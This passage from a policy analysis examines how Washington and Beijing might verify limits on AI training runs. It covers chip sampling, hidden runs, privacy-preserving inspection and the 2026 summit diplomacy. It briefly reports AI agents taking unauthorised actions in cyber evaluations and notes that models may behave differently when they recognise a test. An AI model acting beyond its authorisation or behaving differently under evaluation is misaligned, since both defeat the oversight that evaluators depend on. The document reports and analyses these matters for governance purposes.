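Inspectors who check 11 chips have a 10 per cent chance of detecting a violation, which was enough to deter a security seeker in the earlier illustrations. Checking 92 chips raises the chance to 60 per cent, which was enough to deter an opportunist. Checking 299 raises it to 95 per cent, and a very suspicious government needed slightly more than that before one clean inspection would reassure it. The most suspicious government therefore needs about 27 times as many checks as the most trusting one, but 299 chips are still only about 0.03 per cent of a million.

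A run of a given size is harder to detect when a country has declared more chips, because it uses a smaller share of them. A run on 10,000 chips uses 1 per cent of a million chips but only 0.1 per cent of ten million. With ten million, inspectors would need to sample 2,995 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding the run. An equal quota for both countries, like those discussed in 1963, could therefore have quite unequal effects. If each allowed 299 chips to be sampled, the chance of finding the run would be 95 per cent in a country with a million chips but only 26 per cent in one with ten million.

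Inspectors would not recognise all misuse. If they missed half of it at random, they could compensate by doubling the sample. But a disguise that defeats their test will defeat it every time. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival has such a disguise, the probability of detection cannot exceed 80 per cent, however many chips the inspectors examine.

The calculation covers only declared chips, because inspectors can sample only what is on the list. Even checking every declared chip would not find a training run on hidden ones. Inspectors of Soviet missile bases had the same problem with any missile that had never been at a declared site. Finding hidden chips would depend on factory records, intelligence and people willing to talk.

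### What would reassure a frightened state

A security seeker mainly wants to know that its rival is not racing ahead. It fears a sudden leap by the other side, and will hurry its own work if it believes one is coming. A small hidden run matters less to such a state than the general pace, so it could get much of what it needs from a register of chips, inspectors who count them, and slow data links at sites that are not supposed to train large models. Scher and Thiergart estimate that these measures need less than a year of preparation.

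Inspections would have to be mutual, since a China racing out of fear would need to see inside American data centres.

Declarations could also make matters worse. The agreement does not cap training, so a government can announce ten large runs in a year without violating it, and its rival may respond by planning twelve. Each side would then correctly conclude from the register that the other was racing. Daley's claim that warning makes surprise less harmful still holds, but two frightened governments might want an actual limit, which would give each a stronger reason to cheat and so require better verification.

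A state in this position should also worry about false alarms, which become more common as samples grow. Suppose one compliant chip in 2,000 produces a suspicious record by accident. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 6 per cent if inspectors examine 11 chips each month, and about 83 per cent if they examine 299. Two governments that adopted the strict standard could expect a false alarm in most years and would need a quiet way to clear it up.

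### Finding a hidden run before it ends

A government that fears an opportunist needs to detect a forbidden training run in time to stop it. Once training ends, the rival can copy the model and store it elsewhere, so destroying the original will not undo the violation. Daley writes that detection after this point provides "information, not a warning." He therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that could begin with tighter inspection or the loss of market access.

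Inspections are less useful the longer governments take to act on them. In a hypothetical case, a forbidden run uses 1 per cent of the declared chips for four months, and inspectors examine 100 random chips at the end of each of the first three months. They have a 63 per cent chance of finding the run by the end of the first month, 87 per cent by the end of the second and 95 per cent by the end of the third. If the two governments need two weeks to confirm the finding and stop the run, all three samples are useful and the chance of finding the run in time is 95 per cent. If they need six weeks, the third sample comes too late and the chance falls to 87 per cent. It falls to 63 per cent if they need ten weeks, and to zero if they need more than three months.

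Slowing the run down would not help the cheat here. A run that used a quarter of the chips for four times as long would be harder to find in any one month, but the inspectors would take 15 monthly samples before it finished and have about a 98 per cent chance overall of finding it.

Baker and colleagues note that states can usually speed up detection by checking more often, though costs rise roughly in proportion. Saving a few hours makes little difference if the political decision takes days. The 24-day procedure in the Iran agreement was tolerable for enrichment plants because they are hard to clean up, but a dispute of that length over a data centre could use up much of the time left in a training run.

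An opportunistic rival would choose a hidden site as long as inspectors are better at watching declared ones. A government that holds the deterrence model should therefore put additional money into intelligence and tracking chips from the factory, even if larger samples from declared sites would be easier to negotiate. It also has to decide how it would respond if it found a hidden site. Threatening to resume its own unmonitored training will do little to deter a rival that expects the finished model to give it a lasting lead.

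### A threshold that loses its meaning

The amount of computation used in training is only a rough measure of what a model can do. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given result each year, then after two years a run at a quarter of the threshold would produce a model that had once required a run at the threshold. A state could then train such a model without declaring anything or breaking any rule. Daley points out that developers can also gain new capabilities from a finished model, without a new training run, by letting it compute for longer when people use it.

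Governments could lower the threshold to keep up, but inspectors would then have to cover ever smaller sites. According to Baker and colleagues, 100 high-end gaming processors have about the computing power of 33 AI chips from the same period. A threshold low enough to cover tens of AI chips would therefore require governments to monitor processors that anyone can buy in a shop. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification cannot block a given capability forever, and that its role is to monitor the most advanced work while states prepare defences.

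A security seeker may be content with a few years of reassurance, but a state that expects its rival to be a patient opportunist will ask what happens when the threshold becomes much less useful, just as American critics of the Iran agreement asked what would happen when its restrictions expired.

### Chip time that nobody can explain

Inspectors could try to account for all the time that declared chips spend working by estimating how long the declared jobs should have taken and asking about the rest. The estimate is difficult because the share of a chip's capacity in use ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task and the engineers' skill.

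Suppose a Chinese company declares jobs that ought to take 600,000 chip-days, but its chips have run for a million chip-days. Either its engineers are inefficient or it has used 400,000 chip-days for something else. If inspectors allow for inefficiency, a cheat can use that allowance to hide work, but assuming everyone is efficient would make honest, inefficient companies look guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest technical help to bring honest operators up to the assumed efficiency. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology, which Washington might find hard to accept even if the gain is as modest as they expect.

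An official who trusted China would probably ask for an explanation of the gap, while one who already suspected cheating might want the chips switched off.

Baker and colleagues arrange the possible responses in order of severity. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then look more closely at the site, then request more intrusive access. In an extreme case, they could demand that some or all of the suspected state's computing sites stop work during the investigation. This would end a hidden run at those sites, but it would also seriously set back an innocent country. That country might well suspect that its rival had raised the alarm to slow it down.

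### Inspection and the loss of secrets

According to Daley's summary, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. A state needs to see enough of its rival to judge compliance, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a crisis or war. The trade-off is hardest to manage when satellites are not enough and inspectors have to enter places where forbidden and permitted work go on side by side.

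Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this problem is worse for some technologies than others. It depends, they argue, on how easily an observer can distinguish a weapon from civilian equipment and how closely the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. A missile silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may contain commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Inspecting a fermenter therefore exposes more unrelated information than inspecting a silo, and gives weaker evidence of whether a state is making weapons.

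Daley places AI data centres between these cases. They are big industrial sites like silos, but the same chips may serve a commercial product, permitted research, an intelligence agency and a military programme. An inspector checking whether a run stayed below the threshold might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did secret work.

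Baker and colleagues think a list of who owns which chips is much less sensitive than a model or the code that trains it. A rival might use such a list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. Both countries, however, had large nuclear forces that could survive an attack, and a government that relied on a few enormous data centres might feel more exposed.

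### Whether better monitoring can prevent agreement

Daley argues that better instruments can make an agreement harder. Analysis that finds a forbidden run in a set of records can also reveal a laboratory's schedule or the reliability of a country's chip supply. A state has to consider what its rival could learn from stored data with the tools available in ten years, so it restricts the data. This leaves more doubt about compliance, which opponents at home use to demand stricter verification. Stricter verification requires more access, which revives the fear of spying.

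A small model shows when this would happen. Let *a* be the share of its records that a state opens to inspection, from 0 to 1. Detection is *ka*, the harm from lost secrets is *ma*, and the agreement is worth *B* to the inspected state. It will open its records only until *ma* reaches *B*, so the highest detection probability it will accept is

*Bk* / *m*,

as long as *B* is no greater than *m*. Suppose that *B* is 8, *k* is 0.8 and *m* is 10. The state will open 80 per cent of its records, which gives a detection probability of 0.64, enough to deter the opportunist in the earlier examples. Better analysis then raises *k* to 0.9 but *m* to 16. The state now opens only half its records, and detection falls to 0.45. A regime that would have deterred an opportunist no longer does, although the instruments have improved.

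Daley is right, then, that better monitoring can narrow the room for agreement, but only if the harm from lost secrets grows proportionally faster than the power to detect. Nobody has measured either for AI. The result also depends on the detection standard. If both governments believed they faced a security seeker and required a detection probability of only 0.10, either set of instruments would be enough, and the state would need to open only about an eighth of its records. The feedback Daley describes is mainly a danger for governments that already expect the worst, because they need the access that does the most harm.

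He acknowledges that his argument assumes both countries want the agreement enough to bargain over it, and no verification design can create that interest.

### Proving compliance without showing the work

The main reply is that technology can separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets around it. Harack and colleagues are confident that this will be possible in the long run, and point out that cryptography already makes verification possible on a global scale over the internet. Daley calls the requirement "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on their promise to ignore unrelated secrets.

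One design uses a jointly guarded cluster of computers. The inspecting state supplies the machines and makes sure that nobody tampers with them, while the inspected state controls the building and everything that leaves it. The machines take in records of a training run, repeat parts of the run, and output only a short answer, perhaps just yes or no. Another design relies on confidential computing, a feature of some AI chips that is supposed to let an agreed program examine data without revealing it to whoever wrote the program. The British government's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the American developer Anthropic.

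A pilot between friendly parties is an easy test. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips' security features would withstand a hostile state that possesses the chips. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant features of its own products and those of its competitor AMD. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each country would also have to trust chips or monitoring devices that the other might have designed, so it would want to take samples apart and watch the manufacturing.

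Filtering could work well for the records of a declared run, where the question has a yes-or-no answer. It is harder to apply to a search for hidden chips, because inspectors have to know how many chips a country has and track them from place to place. Chips that reported only a general location would help, but Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that sufficiently secure ones were at least two years away. Privacy technology therefore currently helps least with the search for hidden chips, which is the deterrence model's most demanding requirement.

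A filter also cannot control what intelligence agencies infer by combining a yes-or-no answer with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use. Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but notes that this does not show a whole verification regime could withstand a hostile state.

Daley recommends that the two countries test candidate verification systems together before their negotiating positions become fixed. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear tests, spending two decades on ideas later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks that pace is too slow for AI. He proposes short rounds of trials, perhaps unofficial or run separately in each country at first, to measure what a system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

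## Whether Washington and Beijing can revise their beliefs about each other's AI aims

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. The AI terms the White House published contained nothing about inspection. Most proposed methods for verifying training runs would need both governments' consent, which depends partly on what each believes about the other's aims.

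Officials and scholars in both countries have publicly described the other country's AI aims. Their statements are imperfect evidence of what they believe, because they choose their words for an audience, but the statements indicate which view of its rival each government is willing to defend.

### How Americans describe China

American officials lean towards the deterrence model but also offer some reassurance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If safety depends on being ahead, an agreement that held both countries to the same level would make the United States less safe even if China complied.

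Ten days earlier, Bessent had sounded different when he called for a new dialogue on AI to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Fear of misunderstanding is part of the spiral model. But in the same speech he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, so he seems to hold something like the mixed view Glaser described, in which a rival may be both frightened and greedy.

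Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, tried to reassure Beijing on 1 December. "We are not pursuing the strangulation of China," he said, and he thought the Chinese understood this. But he also insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). Since that balance would not favour China, Chinese leaders could believe everything Colby said about American intentions and still feel unsafe.

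Andrew Harding, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, holds a firmer version of the deterrence model. His *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026) describes the two countries as locked in adversarial competition and advises officials to doubt that guardrails nobody can enforce or verify will "meaningfully constrain Chinese behavior". He wants Washington to judge China by what it follows through on, and he cites slow soybean purchases and a faltering order for Boeing aircraft as signs of bad faith. In late November a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. By Harding's test that should count slightly in China's favour, although an aircraft order is very weak evidence about AI.

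After a Meta executive published an essay on the risk of losing control of AI, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Her position fits neither model, because she sees the threat as the technology and the American companies that build it.

### How Chinese officials and scholars describe the United States

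President Xi Jinping's public language is close to the spiral model, in which guarding against a rival is itself the problem. At the White House on 24 September he said that China and the United States had more reason to cooperate on AI than to compete, and that they should use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other", in the wording of Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). But a country with less access to advanced chips would gain if its rival relaxed, whatever its aims, so an opportunist in Xi's position would have said the same.

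Xi has also complained about American dominance, which is different from misunderstanding. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" (The Daily Jagran, 2026).

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays published in June by scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, objects to American talk of "winning the AI race". Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, argues that as AI systems become more autonomous, governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack and may treat failures as hostile acts. Xiao wants both countries to widen expert dialogues, strengthen their channels for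 major AI incidents, discuss safety testing together and explore confidence-building measures on military AI, and says Washington would also have to stop treating China only as a rival.

Dong Ting, a fellow at the same centre, is more suspicious of American motives. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) accepts that advanced models pose real risks but argues that American safety terms such as "responsible scaling" have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy", protecting chosen companies and making export controls look respectable. Dong thus portrays America as partly sincere and partly greedy. Dong also considers Washington's view, and writes that an open safety pledge without outside verification will not reassure it, however sincere the pledge is. Harding, writing from the opposite camp a month later, also asked for verification. The two would probably still disagree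 about chips, which Harding would keep from China under any agreement.

Open disagreement is narrower among Chinese scholars, which may reflect what they can publish as much as what they think, but there are some differences of emphasis. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising" after the two presidents met in May. Sun Chenghao is more cautious in the Tsinghua collection. Sun thinks nuclear weapons and similar capabilities are too sensitive for much openness in the near term, and would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as assessing the risks of civilian AI.

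### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Officials from the two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump returned to office, the two governments said at a 2025 summit in Busan that they would continue to cooperate on AI, and in May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open an intergovernmental dialogue. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, had also held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019, which Xiao and colleagues drew on for their essays.

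Trump and Xi added a communication channel for AI incidents when they met in Washington in September. The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), also sets up a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Bessent later said he also expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

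Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi asked for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the summit's leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

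Bessent announced the next day that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. American officials had also not explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

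Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes. It is hard to see how inspectors could, because human approval may leave no trace except an entry in a military computer, and records of how a government decides to use force are among its most secret. An opportunistic government could therefore make this promise while giving up almost nothing.

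The promise may still be useful inside each country. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Officers who want to resist that pressure could cite the two presidents' agreement, even if neither government can verify that the other is keeping it.

### A chip rule three days before the summit

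On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rule covers chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power and smuggled chips another 7 per cent.

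American officials presented the rule as prudence. China's Commerce Ministry said it violated the understandings that Trump and Xi had reached, and threatened countermeasures.

How much Beijing should learn from the rule depends on how likely it thinks a United States that wanted only security would have been to issue it. Two Chinese officials who agree on what the rule says can therefore disagree about what it shows of American aims. Suppose, using invented figures, that an official sees a 50 per cent chance that Washington wants to hold China down, and a 90 per cent chance that a government with that aim would issue such a rule. The official's suspicion should rise to 56 per cent if a United States that wanted only security would issue the rule 70 per cent of the time, but to 82 per cent if it would do so only 20 per cent of the time.

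The circumstances favour the smaller change. The administration acted shortly after the president's party lost the midterm elections, and amid spying allegations that involved the chipmaker Nvidia and that China calls groundless. Both gave more influence to those in Washington who wanted tighter controls. Such political pressure can produce a restrictive rule whatever the president's long-term aims are.

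Beijing seems to have reasoned roughly this way. Its officials attributed the controls to divisions within the administration, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said that American agencies had "different practices" and that China would be patient while Washington decided. On 24 November China extended its suspension of a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment.

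An American could treat the extension as a friendly signal, since China gave up an easy chance to retaliate. But China can reverse the decision, and Xi has domestic reasons to want calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Domestic politics could therefore explain both the American restriction and Chinese restraint, without hostility in the first case or goodwill in the second.

Blaming a rival's hostile acts on a faction limits the damage to trust, but it also makes the rival's friendly acts less informative. If Beijing believes that the agencies made the chip rule against the president's inclination, it can infer little from Trump's warmth about what the agencies will do next. According to The Straits Times, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would stay out of trouble while both men were in power. But Trump has two years left in office, and confidence based on his friendship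 with Xi may not last after he leaves.

The controls also give China a reason to behave in ways that worry Washington. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that the United States still lets them buy, because they were building their own. Someone who holds the deterrence model may see this as a bid for technological power, while someone who holds the spiral model may see a country protecting itself against being cut off. Chinese buyers reportedly also feared that Boeing aircraft would leave them dependent on American support that Washington could later restrict. Harding finds that complaint odd from a government that has used other countries' dependence on its supplies against them. His point is fair, but the Chinese fear is still real.

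The new rule may also make verification harder. Companies that rent out chips abroad know who their customers are, and host governments can ask them for that information. If the rule drives Chinese developers onto chips inside China, the United States may face a rival that has less computing power but is harder to monitor.

American developers also complain that Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen signs of this at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Copying saves money for any company that is behind, so even a proven case would reveal little about the Chinese government's aims. Copying would matter more for an agreement based on the size of training runs, because a developer that trains on the outputs of a rival's model may need less computation to match that model and could stay below the threshold.

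### What an opportunist would lose by imitating each signal

Each government could take several steps to make its stated aims more believable. The table ranks five of them by how much they would disadvantage a state that intended to cheat.

| Signal | Loss to an opportunist that imitates it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of good intent | Almost nothing | Both governments have made many |
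| Reports of AI incidents | Little if it can choose what to report, more if the other side can check | Channel agreed in September, with no public definition of an incident |
| Joint tests of verification tools | Some technical knowledge, and a greater risk of getting caught later | Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices, which is a smaller step |
| Foreign access to data centres | Commercial and military secrets, and possible exposure of hidden work | Absent from the September terms |
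| A monitored pause in large training runs | Months of progress, as well as possible exposure | Absent from the September terms, and hard to reconcile with Trump's position |

Incident reports could become more informative than their place in the table suggests. In a hypothetical year, China has ten serious incidents and American intelligence independently learns of three. If China reports all ten, its list will include those three. If it reports only five and doesn't know which ones the Americans have found, the chance that its list includes all three is one in twelve. An American official who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that China was reporting only half its incidents in this way should lower that estimate to about 8 per cent if all three appear.

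Comparing the incidents a rival reports with those already detected works only while each side keeps secret what it has detected. If Chinese officials could guess which incidents the Americans knew about, they would report exactly those, and the match would prove nothing. The two governments also need to agree on what counts as an incident. Otherwise, either can leave something embarrassing off its list and later say that it did not qualify.

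Washington and Beijing might jointly repeat parts of a small, harmless training run to see whether a verification method works. Such a test would do more to prepare for verification than to reveal either side's intentions. An opportunistic state would lose little by joining, and might hope to learn how to defeat the method. But if the test succeeded, that state would have helped develop a method that could catch it cheating.

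Access to data centres is the first step that could expose a cheat directly. As in the illustration of Soviet inspections, consent distinguishes an honest state from a cheat only if inspectors would probably detect cheating and an honest state could tolerate the loss of secrets. The second condition is hard to meet for AI because a data centre may contain a company's most valuable product, so Washington would have to persuade American companies as well as Beijing to allow access.

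If the estimate of smuggled chips is roughly right, a full and honest register of China's chips would reveal hardware that Chinese companies had obtained in breach of American controls. A security-seeking China might leave those chips out to avoid punishment, and inspectors who found them later would conclude that it had lied. Iraq faced the same problem in the 1990s. The United States could reduce the problem for China by promising not to penalise anyone for chips declared by a certain date, though Congress might regard that as a reward for smuggling.

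A monitored pause would set back the leading country more. Harding describes the United States as well ahead in hardware and software. A pause in the largest training runs would stop American developers from extending their lead, while Chinese developers could keep catching up by using smaller runs. Washington would therefore learn little about Chinese aims from China's acceptance of a pause. An American offer would give Beijing much stronger evidence of American aims, provided Chinese inspectors could confirm that the runs had stopped.

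### Reasons to doubt that beliefs will change

Evidence about a rival's aims goes out of date quickly when the technology changes within months. A government may have kept its word when it had little to gain by breaking it, and a new capability may then increase that gain. As an invented example, suppose Washington sees a 20 per cent chance that China would cheat. Suppose also that in any six months there is a 15 per cent chance that an advance makes cheating attractive to a China that would previously have complied. Without new evidence, Washington's suspicion should rise to 32 per cent after six months. To bring it back to 20 per cent, Washington would need to see an act nearly twice as likely from a security seeker as from an opportunist, and it would need to see another such act every six months.

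Reassuring a rival was easier with missiles, because a missile that posed little threat usually still posed little a year later. Soviet leaders could therefore persuade their rivals gradually, while Chinese and American leaders may have to reassure each other again with each generation of AI models.

Secrecy about AI is also a poor guide to intent, because a Chinese or American laboratory may keep foreigners away from its models only to protect its business from competitors.

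Americans who see China as a rising state also have difficulty judging its aims from its current behaviour, because a patient opportunist would cooperate until it was stronger. Harding quotes an estimate that the United States has 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that no longer lacks computing power. Anyone who accepts this estimate will discount Chinese good behaviour before about 2029 and worry that Washington will have lost much of its leverage by then.

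### Reasons to expect some change

Recent incidents have given both governments a common danger. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled cyber evaluations. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the tests caused no known harm. Dong cites the report as evidence that capable systems are hard to control. A secret, rushed training run is worth less to its developers if they might not be able to control the resulting system, so a lower chance of detection is enough to deter them.

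Bessent's remarks show why a common danger may not be enough to produce cooperation. He considers some AI models dangerous, but the ones he named were Chinese, and his answer was for the United States to stay ahead. Officials will cooperate only if they think the danger comes at least partly from the technology itself and not just from the people who own it.

Even a government that expects the worst would benefit from warnings. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American network by accident, a message from Beijing before the Americans traced the attack could prevent the kind of misreading that Xiao fears. But a deliberate attacker could send the same message as an excuse, so the warning would need some supporting evidence. Dong suggests tamper-evident records of which model was running, what tools it used and what it did.

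Dong argues more broadly that the usual order, in which governments build trust before they cooperate, is wrong. Cold War arms control relied on satellites, seismic stations and inspectors so that neither side had to depend on the other's goodwill, and Dong thinks American and Chinese scientists should develop similar tools for AI now. The history supports this only in part. Satellites and distant seismometers needed no consent, and Moscow accepted intrusive inspection of its forces only under a leader who was changing Soviet policy in many other ways. There is no equally good way to monitor AI from outside, so the tools would depend on consent much earlier than they did in arms control.

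Dong also proposes to verify something narrower than a limit on training. Outside experts would test whether a model can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive people. Dong acknowledges that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and that checks would have to be continuous and assume that someone is trying to evade them. Even so, the checks would cover only the models that a developer handed over, so Washington could use them to judge whether a Chinese product was safe but not to find out whether a secret project existed.

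That would still be progress for a government that worries mainly about accidents. It would also give American and Chinese specialists practice in agreeing on what counts as adequate evidence, which Washington and Moscow never managed to do in the test ban talks.

### Modest talks or binding limits

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials support talks on AI safety because they give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument should appeal to Americans who distrust Beijing, because it justifies talks as a source of intelligence and doesn't require faith in Chinese promises. But Chinese officials can read the argument too, and may say less as a result.

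Modest talks also fit the present politics better than a treaty would. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) cites analysts who said its working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Military contacts have grown in the same way. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in early November, and a maritime working group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. But progress on a memorandum on preventing accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

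George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, recommends starting with easier subjects such as farm trade, which could build trust for harder ones (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A farm deal may help the negotiators get to know each other, but it is weak evidence about either side's AI aims. The Soviet Union kept a missile agreement while breaking one on biological weapons, and the gains from cheating differ at least as much between trade and AI as they did between those two agreements.

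Supporters of binding limits argue that talks require little of either side. An opportunistic government can attend a dialogue, endorse human control and report a few minor incidents without slowing its AI work. Harding's objection to unverifiable guardrails applies here, though he draws a different conclusion from it. If a sudden lead in AI could be decisive, governments need a rule that a rival would lose something by breaking, and inspectors who can detect a breach in time. Waiting may also make such a rule harder to write, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model.

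Ansari's proposed pause would not meet this need by itself. It would be an American law, and a China that feared the United States could not be sure that secret government projects had stopped as well. Supporters of the deterrence model would add that China might use the time to catch up. A pause would have to bind both countries and include monitoring to answer these objections. Neither government has shown in public that it would accept monitoring, and Trump's words in Shenzhen make American acceptance less likely while he is president.

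In the near term, the stronger case is for talks that include small, checkable commitments. These would not protect either country from a determined opportunist, so a government that thinks a secret breakthrough is likely and would be decisive would be right to find them inadequate. But that government has no verified limit available now, and refusing the talks would not help it get one. The main risk is that leaders will mistake friendly dialogue for evidence of compliance and relax their own intelligence work.

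Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December, before a trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. In Shenzhen they had agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The plan could define which AI incidents each side must report, which would not require opening anyone's data centres or settling the dispute over chips.
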